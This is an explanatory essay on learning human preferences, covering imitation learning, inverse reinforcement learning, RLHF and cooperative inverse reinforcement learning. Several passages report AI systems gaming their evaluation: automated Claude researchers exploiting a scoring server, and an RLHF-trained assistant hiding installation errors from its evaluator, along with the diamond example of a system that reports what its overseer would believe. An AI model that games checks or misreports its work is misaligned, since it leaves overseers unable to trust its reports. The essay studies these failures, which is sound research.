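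In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested whether errors also cancel when a network imitates many different people. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next character in records of chess games from Lichess. The training data did not include the rules, the board or the players' ratings. One network learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300, and a third from those up to 1500.

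Zhang and colleagues first prove a version of Christiano's point. If every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, a perfect imitator earns the average of the players' rewards, which can't be higher than the best player's. The imitator can do better if the experimenters lower its temperature, a setting that controls how strongly it favours its most probable moves. Near a temperature of zero, the players in effect vote, because the imitator always plays the move they chose most often.

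Suppose two players face positions with five possible moves, only one of them good. One player knows the good move in half the positions, the other knows it in the other half, and each guesses at random when they don't know it. Each is right 60% of the time. In their combined record, the good move in every position has a probability of 0.6 and each bad move 0.1. An imitator that picks moves with these probabilities is also right 60% of the time, but one that always plays the most probable move is never wrong.

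The networks limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, based on 300 games each against Stockfish, a chess program. For the weaker network, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This is consistent with the network mostly avoiding occasional blunders.

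The network limited to players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves it had learned from. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that more than random mistakes separates a 1500 player from a 2000 player. They also stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human ability. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats removing errors as one of three ways to surpass the sources of the data, along with selecting among different people's skills and generalising from them. In its experiments with simulated experts, diverse data again helped.

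Voting can make matters worse if people share a mistake. It corrects for the commuter who takes the river road by accident on 27% of mornings. But the commuter who wrongly believes that the highway takes 50 minutes uses the river road on 88% of mornings, and always following her most frequent choice lowers her average reward from −2.88 to −3. Data from her neighbours won't help if they share her belief.

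### Pursuing the goal better than the demonstrator

A machine can sometimes beat a person while knowing very little about what they want. Umar Syed and Robert Schapire proved this in 2007 for rewards that are weighted sums of features, where the machine knows which features raise the reward and which lower it. Suppose it knows that the commuter dislikes driving time and doesn't dislike river views, but not how much either matters. The commuter with v = 0 averages 22.7 minutes and 0.27 views a trip. If the city opens a new river road that takes 20 minutes, using it every day means less driving and more views, which is better whatever the weights.

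Syed and Schapire set this up as a game. The machine picks a policy, and an imagined opponent picks the weights that make this policy look worst compared with the demonstrator's. The machine can always match the demonstrator by copying them, and it does better if some policy scores higher than the demonstrator's under every permitted set of weights. With only the two original roads, saving time means losing views, so improvement isn't guaranteed. Even when the machine does better than the demonstrator, it hasn't learned how many minutes a river view is worth.

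Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that this approach needs features designed by hand. Their method, T-REX, instead needs someone to rank the demonstrations. It looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations were better than others, whereas standard IRL looks for one that makes them all look nearly optimal, which is a bad idea if they are all poor. If the better demonstrations of a game show more broken bricks, T-REX can learn that breaking bricks is good, and a capable agent trained on that reward can then break far more than any demonstrator did.

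The method trains a network to score each moment of play, then adds up the scores over each stretch and compares the totals using the Bradley–Terry formula. A reward of zero everywhere, which is compatible with any single demonstrator, can't explain why one recording ranks above another.

Brown and colleagues tested this on eight Atari games. For each game, they used twelve recordings of a program playing at different stages of its training. They hid the game score from the reward network, then trained a new player on the network's learned reward. The table gives the true scores for six of the games.

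| Game | Best demonstration | Player trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

The new player beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, though each figure is the best of three training runs. The very high Q*bert score is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the learned reward tracked the true score poorly in that game and the player gained most of its advantage by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, a trick that appeared in none of the recordings.

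These rankings came from the true scores. With recordings of human novices, also ranked by true score, T-REX beat the best human demonstration in three of five games. Brown and colleagues then asked paid workers to compare the program's recordings. The workers' majority judgements agreed with the true scores on 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and the new player still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games. So the people supplying the rankings didn't have to play well, as long as they recognised better play fairly often.

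In simulated robot tasks, Brown and colleagues could replace the ranking with the order in which a learner produced its attempts, assuming that later ones were better. But watching a learner has limits as a way to find out what it wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves that if the learner's average regret shrinks to zero, watching it can reveal the best action but not, in general, how the other actions compare. *TROFI* (2025) applies the ranking method to fixed collections of recorded behaviour, and people need to rank only some of the recordings.

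Rankings don't help when demonstrators are equally good at different things. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) handles this case by requiring an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses through mistakes. The method keeps only the reward functions under which no demonstrator loses more than their limit.

Suppose we know that the commuter, who takes the river road on 27% of mornings, loses at most 0.3 a trip on average. If v is below 1, the average loss from taking the river road is 0.27 × (1 − v) a trip. If v is above 1, the average loss from taking the highway is 0.73 × (v − 1). So v must be between −0.11 and 1.41. A second driver with the same preferences takes the river road on 5% of mornings and loses at most 0.05 a trip on average, which narrows the range to between 0 and 1.05, even if neither driver is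 optimal.

Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that moved the agent elsewhere. Each simulated demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The researchers measured how far the best policy under the true reward fell short of the best possible result under the inferred reward, so 0 is a perfect score. Their method scored 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with all twenty. A maximum entropy method stayed near 0.55 because it assigned high rewards to whatever the demonstrators did often.

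They then trained a small language model on demonstrators who each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. With all five demonstrators, the model rated the correct response above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The maximum entropy method did so only 32% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The limits have to come from somewhere else. If we had assumed that the first commuter loses at most 0.2 a trip, v would have to be at least 0.26, which excludes the true value of 0. When nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance, which requires another way to tell good performance from bad.

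### A weak teacher and a stronger student

A student can also outdo its teacher because it is already more capable. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong language model on answers from a much weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising machines more capable than themselves. GPT-4, trained on answers from a GPT-2-level model with a method that reinforced its own confident answers, performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on standard language tasks. The weak answers showed GPT-4 which task to do, and it already had much of the skill.

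Suppose the highway takes 22 minutes on two mornings with identical traffic. The teacher labels one morning 20 and the other 26, so its average squared error is 10. The student is built to predict the same time for identical traffic, so it gives the single answer closest to both labels, 23, and its squared error is 1. Its average squared disagreement with the teacher is 9, exactly equal to the reduction in error. But if the teacher labels both mornings 26, the student has no inconsistency to correct and learns the wrong answer.

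*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a related result for another measure of error. Under certain assumptions, the student beats the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. According to the paper, the main limits are the teacher's quality and the training objective, and a student trained for too long on a weak teacher's answers will pick up the teacher's errors.

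Burns and colleagues got much weaker results when they trained models to predict which chatbot answer people would prefer, which is the task closest to value learning. One possible reason is that a strong model's knowledge of language or arithmetic isn't enough to tell which of two acceptable answers someone will like better.

In 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described an experiment with a small student model and an even smaller teacher. Researchers measured how much each training method closed the gap between the teacher's performance and the student's full ability. Two people spent seven days improving four promising methods and closed 23% of the gap. Copies of Claude, Anthropic's model, then worked on the problem for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and closed 97%.

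The result did not carry over reliably. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the best method closed 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming, but produced no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model. The copies of Claude could also submit their attempts to a server for scoring. Scoring requires the correct answers, which people supervising a much more capable machine might not have. In a technical post, Anthropic says that the copies sometimes exploited the scoring in ways nobody had anticipated, and that the main bottleneck is now designing good evaluations.

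### A check that doesn't depend on people

Go has such a score, because its rules determine who has won. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games. It started with random moves, played millions of games against itself, and won by 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

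DeepMind also trained a network of the same kind on human games for comparison. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but played worse. Because AlphaGo Zero could tell winning from losing, it didn't need to play like people. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* credits much of the progress in reinforcement learning to clear reward functions, such as game scores and wins or losses.

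AlphaGo Zero's games contained no information about what people want, apart from the goal its designers supplied. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* cites a remark by Seb Krier of Google DeepMind that it wasn't clear how anyone would teach human values to such a system.

Mathematics has a comparable check in proof assistants such as Lean. People or machines write proofs in a formal language, and a small program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. An AI system can generate many attempts, keep the ones that pass, and learn from them. The successful attempts may contain arguments that appear nowhere in human writing. AI systems were producing machine-checked proofs by 2026. People can know that the formal statement is true without trusting the system that found the proof.

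But the checker can't verify that the formal statement is what the mathematician meant. Suppose a mathematician wants a theorem about a family of whole numbers but accidentally defines the family as those that are odd and divisible by four. There are no such numbers, so almost any claim about all of them has a very short proof. The checker accepts the proof, but the mathematician learns nothing about the intended family. The checker also can't determine which theorems are worth proving.

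### Skill, facts and what people want

Many fields have a way to check an answer without asking the person who supplied the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that leading AI systems match or exceed experts on standardised tests in a range of professional and scientific subjects, including graduate-level science. The same systems fail at some basic tasks and are often less useful in practice than their test results suggest. Even so, it is hard to argue that learning from people limits a machine to human skill or human knowledge of facts.

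Even research intended to make AI systems safer can work this way if someone has already defined success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), copies of Claude looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The best methods they found beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Scores on public benchmarks determined which methods worked, and people had decided beforehand what those benchmarks should count as deception or flattery. Chen and colleagues contrast this with tasks that are hard to supervise, where a person's flawed judgement might miss the machine's mistakes.

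Traffic sensors can measure how long the highway takes, but not v. The machine may still estimate v better than the commuter does on a particular morning. If the commuter's answers vary with mood, the average over a year could be more reliable than the latest one, just as the helicopter team could infer a better loop from several flawed flights. This assumes that moods are noise around a stable preference. The average would be misleading if the commuter had gradually come to like the river, or if every answer reflected the same false belief. The helicopter team could ask the pilot whether a flip should stay in one place, but the expert on v is the commuter, whose answers the machine is trying to correct.

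## What can a learned model say about outcomes that no person has judged?

The commuter can judge the river road and the highway from years of driving on both. But a machine that acts for the commuter will also bring about outcomes nobody has judged. The city may open a tunnel the commuter has never driven through. The machine may save two minutes by cutting across a school playground while the commuter is reading, so the commuter approves of the trip without knowing what happened. The commuter may get a job offer from abroad and have no opinion yet about living there. A reward function learned from past judgements will still give each of these outcomes a number, and checking that number takes different evidence in each case.

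### A robot that has never seen lava

A learned reward can still be reliable in a new situation. If the tunnel takes 15 minutes and the commuter cares only about minutes and river views, the learned reward for the tunnel is −1.5, and there is good reason to trust that figure. It becomes less reliable if the commuter may also care about a feature that no earlier drive had, such as being underground.

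*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet dirt and grass, so she writes a reward function that favours getting there quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then comes to a field of lava and drives in, because Alice never thought of lava and so gave it no penalty.

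Their remedy is to treat the reward function Alice wrote, which they call the proxy, as evidence about what she wants. She wrote it for a training environment of dirt and grass, so it is good evidence only about dirt and grass. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour in the training environment that is good by the designer's true reward function:

P(proxy | w) ∝ exp(β × w·φ(proxy)).

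Here w is the list of true weights, one for each feature, and φ(proxy) lists how much of each feature a robot following the proxy would meet in training. Multiplying each amount by its weight and adding up gives w·φ(proxy), the true reward that the proxy earns there. This is Boltzmann rationality again, except that the choice is now which reward function to write, and β says how good Alice is at writing them. Bayes' rule then gives

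P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ(proxy)) / Z(w),

where P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees the proxy, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every proxy Alice could have written. Without Z(w), the robot would favour any w that gave high rewards to everything.

The training environment has no lava, so the lava entry in φ is zero for every proxy. Changing the lava weight in w therefore changes neither the exponential nor Z(w), and the robot learns nothing about lava from Alice's proxy. If it initially considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely, it still does after reading the proxy. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, and the robot can take either a 4-step route with one step across lava or an 8-step detour that avoids it.

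| Lava weight | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +10 | 6 | −8 |
| **Average** | −4 | −8 |
| **Worst case** | −14 | −8 |

A robot that takes the proxy literally uses a lava weight of 0 and drives through. So does a robot that maximises its average reward, because the average lava weight is 0 too. Ramachandran and Amir proved that acting on the average is best, but only if the probabilities are worth relying on, and nobody chose these three lava weights with any care. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a cautious rule. The robot draws a sample of weights from the probabilities it has calculated, finds the worst total for each route under any of them, and takes the route whose worst total is highest:

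max over routes, of min over sampled w, of w·φ(route).

In this example, it takes the detour. A stricter version finds the worst weights separately for each step of the route. This worked better in a preliminary comparison, probably because a small sample may not contain any one set of weights that is pessimistic about every kind of terrain.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Adding a constant to a feature everywhere makes no difference to a robot that maximises its average reward, but it can change which route has the best worst case. The researchers got the best results by measuring rewards relative to the average in training, which makes a very uncertain robot fall back on behaviour similar to what Alice expected. They thought the right reference point depends on the situation.

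The experiments tested the method in simulated grids. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. The cautious robot drove into lava much less often than one that followed the proxy literally. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed, and one of them reported lava as the target. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. In a harder test, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. It could still avoid lava if Alice had fitted her proxy directly to those numbers. All the methods did worse if a program first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the program sometimes classified lava as target.

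The robot avoids lava without having learned that lava is bad. If the new terrain had been gold, with a weight of +10, the same rule would have reduced the robot's reward by 14. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that asking the designer questions will be important. Data about lava, such as its temperature, would also help if the robot already knew that Alice wants it back undamaged. More data about whether Alice prefers dirt or grass would not help. The method also requires the robot to consider the true reward function or one close to it. No human designers took part in the experiment.

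### Leaving out something that people care about

Alice could not have been expected to plan for lava, but designers also leave out things they know about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the system's reward counts only revenue and quality.

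In their example, the designers value the sum of all four attributes. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts with revenue and quality at 3 each and the other two at 6.4 each. The system then raises revenue and quality together.

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Sum the system maximises | Sum the designers want |
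|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the system improves the site even by the designers' full standard. After the second row, it makes the site worse, although its own score keeps rising.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that the reward includes. In the table, the damage stops at 14.1 because no attribute can fall below zero. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the designers' total eventually drops below any given level. This holds for every incomplete reward exactly when, for each level of utility, the possible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, any change to the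 world, taken far enough, must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are a common reason, because the tenth unit of revenue is worth less to the designers than what they give up for it.

The theorem is about a system that pursues a fixed reward as far as it can. An incomplete reward can do good at first, as it does in the table, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. The theorem also doesn't require that a programmer wrote the reward by hand. A reward model trained on people's comparisons can be incomplete in the same way if the options they compared never differed in well-being, because their answers then contain no information about how much well-being matters.

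The paper proposes two remedies. The system could leave every omitted attribute as it found it, in which case any gain in its own score is a real gain. But it would have to know which attributes those are, and nobody told it about them. Alternatively, people could keep changing the reward so that at each stage it includes the attributes that currently bring them the most extra utility for the resources used. In the table, these are revenue and quality until all four attributes reach 5, when the designers should stop the system or give it a different reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that changing the reward this way leads to improvement if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

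A reward function can also go wrong by including something it shouldn't. People value petrol because it gets them to places, but a machine might learn a small reward for having petrol as well as a large one for arriving. Suppose arriving at the office earns 100 once a day, and every minute at the petrol station earns 1. A machine that stays at the station all day earns 1,440 without going to the office. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses this kind of error and gives an example in which even a slight reward for a means leads to severe misalignment. In that example, the real goal has a much larger reward, but pursuing it requires the machine to go a long time without any reward. A record of the commuter filling the tank before each trip would fit someone who values petrol only as a means and someone who also values it for itself. A record of the commuter driving past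 the station with a full tank would help to tell the two apart.

### Is the diamond still there?

Changing the reward as problems appear works only if somebody can see that diversity has fallen, and sometimes nobody can. A 2021 Alignment Research Center report on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a system to report information it has but wouldn't otherwise reveal, uses the example of a diamond in a guarded vault. An AI system runs the vault's defences while the owner watches through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the lens, the owner still sees what looks like the diamond. But the system, which has to predict events inside the vault to guard it, may contain the information that the diamond is gone.

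The owner could train the system to answer "Is the diamond still there?" using cases where the owner knows the answer. But two different rules would get all those cases right. The system could report whether the diamond is there according to its own model of the vault, or it could predict what the owner would say after looking at the camera. The two rules give the same answer whenever the owner would be right. They differ in the case of the photograph, where the owner would give the wrong label. If the training data contains a few such mistakes, a system that predicts the owner's answers will fit the data better than one that reports the truth.

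More cases of the same kind can't solve this. The owner could stage thefts and label them correctly, which would count against a system that predicts what people say after looking at the camera. But a system that predicts what a careful inspector would say after opening the vault would also match those labels, and it would be wrong about any trick that fools the inspector.

### Rewarding what looks good

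A chatbot may read dozens of web pages before it answers, and the user who gives the answer a thumbs-up hasn't seen any of them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes what RLHF does when evaluators see only part of what happened.

In their model, an evaluator sees some evidence, forms beliefs about what could have produced it, and averages the rewards of those possibilities. The evaluator then compares outcomes using these averages, with the usual Boltzmann noise. Standard RLHF assumes the evaluator saw everything. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns how good each outcome looks to the evaluator and trains the system to do whatever looks best.

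Every policy then has a real value and an apparent value. The difference between them is

apparent value − real value = average overestimate − average underestimate,

where the averages are over everything the policy might lead to. Lang and colleagues compare the policy that RLHF selects with the policy that is really best, in cases where they differ and neither would do as well by the other's standard. They prove that the selected policy must have at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, it looks better than the best policy and the evaluator overestimates it by more. In overjustification, it is worse than the best policy but the evaluator underestimates it by less. Nothing here requires the system to intend to deceive anyone.

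The theorem holds because the selected policy looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, so its apparent value minus its real value must be greater than the best policy's. By the equation, its average overestimate must be larger than the best policy's, or its average underestimate smaller. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same evidence.

Their main example is an assistant that has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package that depends on it. The evaluator reads only the log. The driver is worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, which subtracts a further 1 if the installation fails, because the evaluator would rather know about the failure. Suppose half of all attempts fail. If the log mentions only the driver, the evaluator thinks the assistant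 is equally likely to have stopped there or to have hidden a failed CUDA installation.

| After installing the driver | Real value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

A hidden failure is worth 1 − 5 − 1, or −5. The evaluator averages this with the 1 for stopping and rates the log at −2. A success is worth 11, and the evaluator rates it at 11, so hiding errors has an apparent value of half of 11 plus half of −2, which is 4.5. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to hide its errors, even though the evaluator would rather it didn't and already thinks that such a log is as likely as not to hide a failure.

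More suspicion would help in this case. If the evaluator thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 83%, logging errors would look best. But suspicion can also lead to the wrong choice. Suppose only one attempt in ten succeeds, so that the assistant ought to stop after the driver, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a short log means a hidden failure. Stopping is worth 1, but the evaluator values it at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with full logging is worth −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly. RLHF then selects an installation that will probably fail because the evaluator can see everything that happened, an error called overjustification.

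An evaluator who knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly about it would not make these mistakes on average, but few people know exactly how the systems they rate behave.

### Taking the evaluator's beliefs into account

If RLHF doesn't account for what evaluators believe, an obvious solution is to model their beliefs. We would then interpret a rating of −2 for the short log as a rating of a gamble between two possibilities. This resembles inferring a commuter's preferences when we know how long they think the highway takes.

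Lang and colleagues show that even a machine that knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly and has unlimited comparisons can't detect a change to the rewards if, under those beliefs, the change averages out to zero for each thing the evaluator might see. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the evaluator thinks both equally likely, the machine can learn from the comparisons that their average reward is 11, but the comparisons would be the same if success with normal logging were worth 1 and success with hidden errors 21. A machine that settled on those values would hide its errors even with a perfect model of the evaluator.

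This is worse than the ambiguity from potential shaping, which leaves the best policy in the same environment unchanged. Here the possible rewards can have different best policies even for the task that the evaluator judged. How much remains ambiguous depends on the task. In another of their examples, an assistant installs a package called NumPy, and the log shows nothing if the installation succeeds. The evaluator can't distinguish a successful installation from no attempt, but their comparisons still determine the value of every sequence of events up to a constant.

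Lang and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs the machine knew. In four settings where standard RLHF chose the wrong policy, a method that took those beliefs into account chose the right one in all but the CUDA case from the table. In one of the three successes, the rewards were still ambiguous according to the theory, and they attributed that success to luck.

With real people, someone would have to find out what each evaluator believes about events they didn't see. Lang and colleagues suggest learning a model of these beliefs instead of specifying one by hand. The model would cover only the features that matter to the reward, since nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a computer. They prove that if the comparisons would determine the rewards given a correct model of beliefs, small errors in that model cause only small errors in the result. The proof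 doesn't cover cases like CUDA, where the rewards remain ambiguous even with a correct model.

Giving the evaluator better evidence may be simpler than building a better model of the evaluator. In the CUDA case, someone could show the evaluator the commands as well as the log. For larger tasks, Lang and colleagues mention combining many cheap ratings with a few expensive ones from people who have seen everything. They also mention asking the system what it did, but getting a reliable answer runs into the diamond problem again, which they describe as unsolved.

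### What someone would want if they knew more

In the examples so far, the person wanted something definite, even if the machine couldn't find out what it was. The owner wants the diamond, and the evaluator wants to know about errors. But people are undecided on some questions, and would change their minds about others if they learned more.

The philosopher Peter Railton described a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. If he knew, he would want clear fluids instead. Railton proposed that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of that person would want them to pursue in their actual situation. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a similar idea for the whole of humanity, called "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more,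 thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Nate Soares has discussed this idea as part of value learning, because a machine that simply does what its operators intend will also carry out intentions based on ignorance.

A machine could probably help Lonnie, because he already wants to feel better and medical data can show which drink will achieve that. Information would change his craving for milk but not his desire to feel better. The commuter with the job offer is a harder case. Suppose that after a year abroad the commuter would rate life there at 8 and life at home at 5, but after another year at home would reverse those ratings. Both predictions could be correct, and knowing both wouldn't settle which future to choose. What a person would want after learning more may depend on what they learn first and whom they discuss it with, so there may be no single answer.

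Yudkowsky argues that a machine should act where the extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they don't. That seems sensible, but it gives the commuter no advice. Different people's wishes may also agree on very little.

In *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), Armstrong argues that a machine that learns from people would have to settle questions they haven't settled themselves. His examples include how to balance procrastination against obsessive focus, what to do when someone's words and actions point to different preferences, and questions in population ethics, such as whether it is better to have more people or happier ones. The machine would need to keep settling such questions as it and the people changed, in situations nobody can imagine yet.

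In the comments, Wei Dai adds that many people don't know what their values are or how to find out, and that others are mistaken about theirs. Paul Christiano describes an alternative that he believes is close to Stuart Russell's view. In his alternative, a machine could learn how people prefer to think through moral questions and then do that thinking in a way they endorse, without learning an answer about population ethics directly.

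A machine can learn from people's behaviour which advisers they trust, which arguments they later regret having accepted, and whether they like to sleep on a decision. But people also make mistakes about how to think, and their behaviour alone can't show which habits of reflection a machine should follow and which it should correct. Wei Dai expects moral philosophy to be one of the last activities to benefit much from AI, because we don't know how to recognise a correct solution. In mathematics, by contrast, a proof checker can do this.

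Preferences that don't exist yet also create a problem if the machine can influence them. Armstrong worries that a machine would push people into confirming whichever preference was easiest to satisfy. A commenter called jessicata replies with an example. Suppose the machine puts a 40% chance on someone liking heroin, which would make a dose worth 5, and a 60% chance on them disliking it, which would make it worth −5. A dose is then worth −1 on average, so the machine doesn't give one. It also expects to learn nothing extra from giving one, because it treats the person's preference as a fact settled before it acted. Christiano agrees that ordinary Bayesian value learning works this way. The reply seems right if the preference existed beforehand. It is less reassuring about the commuter, who had no earlier preference to protect and will come to prefer whichever country they live in.

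### Values with an evolutionary history

A better-informed person would know where their values came from. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) consider what this means for machines that are supposed to share those values. They start from a thought experiment, adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce, in which you believe baobab trees are native to Australia and then discover that somebody once gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any reason to hold it.

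According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection is like the pill: it shaped our values, and it favoured values that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not those values were correct. If both claims are true, our values are unjustified. Some philosophers apply the argument to all moral values, and others only to some, such as self-interest, the desire for retribution or the belief that humans matter more than other animals.

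Dale and Saad call these arguments extremely controversial and don't claim that they succeed. They note the objection that the same reasoning would undermine too many of our other beliefs. But they argue that a machine built to follow human preferences will have to deal with the arguments anyway. Suppose the machine follows what people would want with full information. If fully informed people would give up some values after learning how those values evolved, the machine should give them up too. The arguments might also affect whose preferences should count. For example, people may be inclined to ignore the interests of digital minds, if there are any, only because our ancestors never had the chance to cooperate with one.

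One might avoid the problem by denying that there are moral facts independent of what people think. If moral facts are whatever people would agree on after careful reflection, a different evolutionary history would have produced different moral facts rather than mistaken people. Dale and Saad reply that an individual's values could still be mistaken. For example, if someone believes that wasting food is always wrong but would drop that belief on reflection after learning about its evolutionary origin, the belief is mistaken by that person's own standard.

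Dale and Saad doubt that inverse reinforcement learning can teach a machine how to respond to debunking arguments. The method would need a large set of examples in which people respond correctly, and there is no uncontroversial set. Experts disagree about which arguments work, and often don't say what anyone should do about them. Dale and Saad think cooperative versions of the method face much the same problem.

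They also think it is safer for a powerful machine to change its values too little than too much. They tentatively suggest a "parliament" of AI systems with very different philosophical outlooks, which could act only if most or all of them agreed. If an argument convinced one system that killing someone was acceptable, it would probably not convince the others, so the parliament would not act. Like the robot's rule about lava, this treats doing nothing unusual as the safe choice, so it would also block an overdue change of values.

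Biologists may be able to discover whether a particular moral belief spread because it helped our ancestors to cooperate. Surveys could show how many people abandon the belief when told it spread this way, and a model trained on the surveys could predict how people who haven't been told would react. The prediction would be equally accurate whether or not people are right to abandon the belief.

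## Does it help if the person teaches and the machine asks?

So far the commuter has driven as though nobody were learning from the drive. A commuter who knows that a machine will take the wheel next week could point out the dangerous bend, or drive both roads and say which they liked better, and the machine could ask questions. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues describe this as a game in which the person and the machine are on the same side, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

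"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" raises two objections to using ordinary IRL to give machines goals. The first is that if a robot observes people seeking out coffee in the morning and adopts the inferred reward as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second is that ordinary IRL assumes the person performs the task efficiently. This is harder to fix, because efficient performance is often a poor lesson. Someone who quickly makes a cup of coffee doesn't show the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot has been left on the hotplate. A good teacher would stop to explain, and a good student might ask what the steam button is for.

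### The rules of the game

A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game has states, actions and transition probabilities, like any Markov decision process, but the next state depends on both players' actions. The reward is R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H is the human's action, a_R is the robot's, and θ (theta) stands for what the person wants. For the commuter, θ could be v, the value of the river view.

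The game begins with a random draw of θ and the starting state, from probabilities that both players know. Only the person sees θ. At each step, both see the state, choose an action, see what the other did, and earn the same reward. The robot can base its choices on all the states and actions so far.

Researchers also call games of this kind assistance games. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell said he used that name broadly and thought of CIRL as formalising one class of assistance games, a class that includes *Inverse Reward Design* and a game about switching a robot off.

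The robot has a reason to ask questions even if nobody programs it to be curious, because better information helps it get more reward. Suppose it has seen the commuter take the highway once and gives v = 3 a probability of 0.14. If it has to choose a road now, it takes the highway, which is worth −2. If it can ask first and the commuter answers truthfully, it takes the river road in the 14% of cases where that is worth 0, which raises the average to −1.72. The answer is worth 0.28 on every morning the robot uses it, so the robot should ask unless the nuisance of the question outweighs that gain. The person has a similar incentive to teach.

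### What the robot needs to remember

Finding the best joint strategy for two cooperating players is extremely hard in general when each has private information. Each player has to consider everything the other might have seen, and the time general methods need grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. CIRL is easier because θ is the only private information.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a problem with one decision-maker, an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players can see, but not θ. Before each move, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the person a list of instructions, such as "if v is 0, take the highway; if v is 3, take the river road". The person, who knows the true θ, follows the matching instruction. The coordinator sees the person's action and updates the probabilities of the different values of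 θ. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of one agent acting without seeing the whole state. Its hidden state is the world state together with θ.

Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, which is the probability it gives to each possible value. The robot doesn't need to store the history behind that belief. The calculation may still be very demanding, because with three possible actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, lists to choose from at every step.

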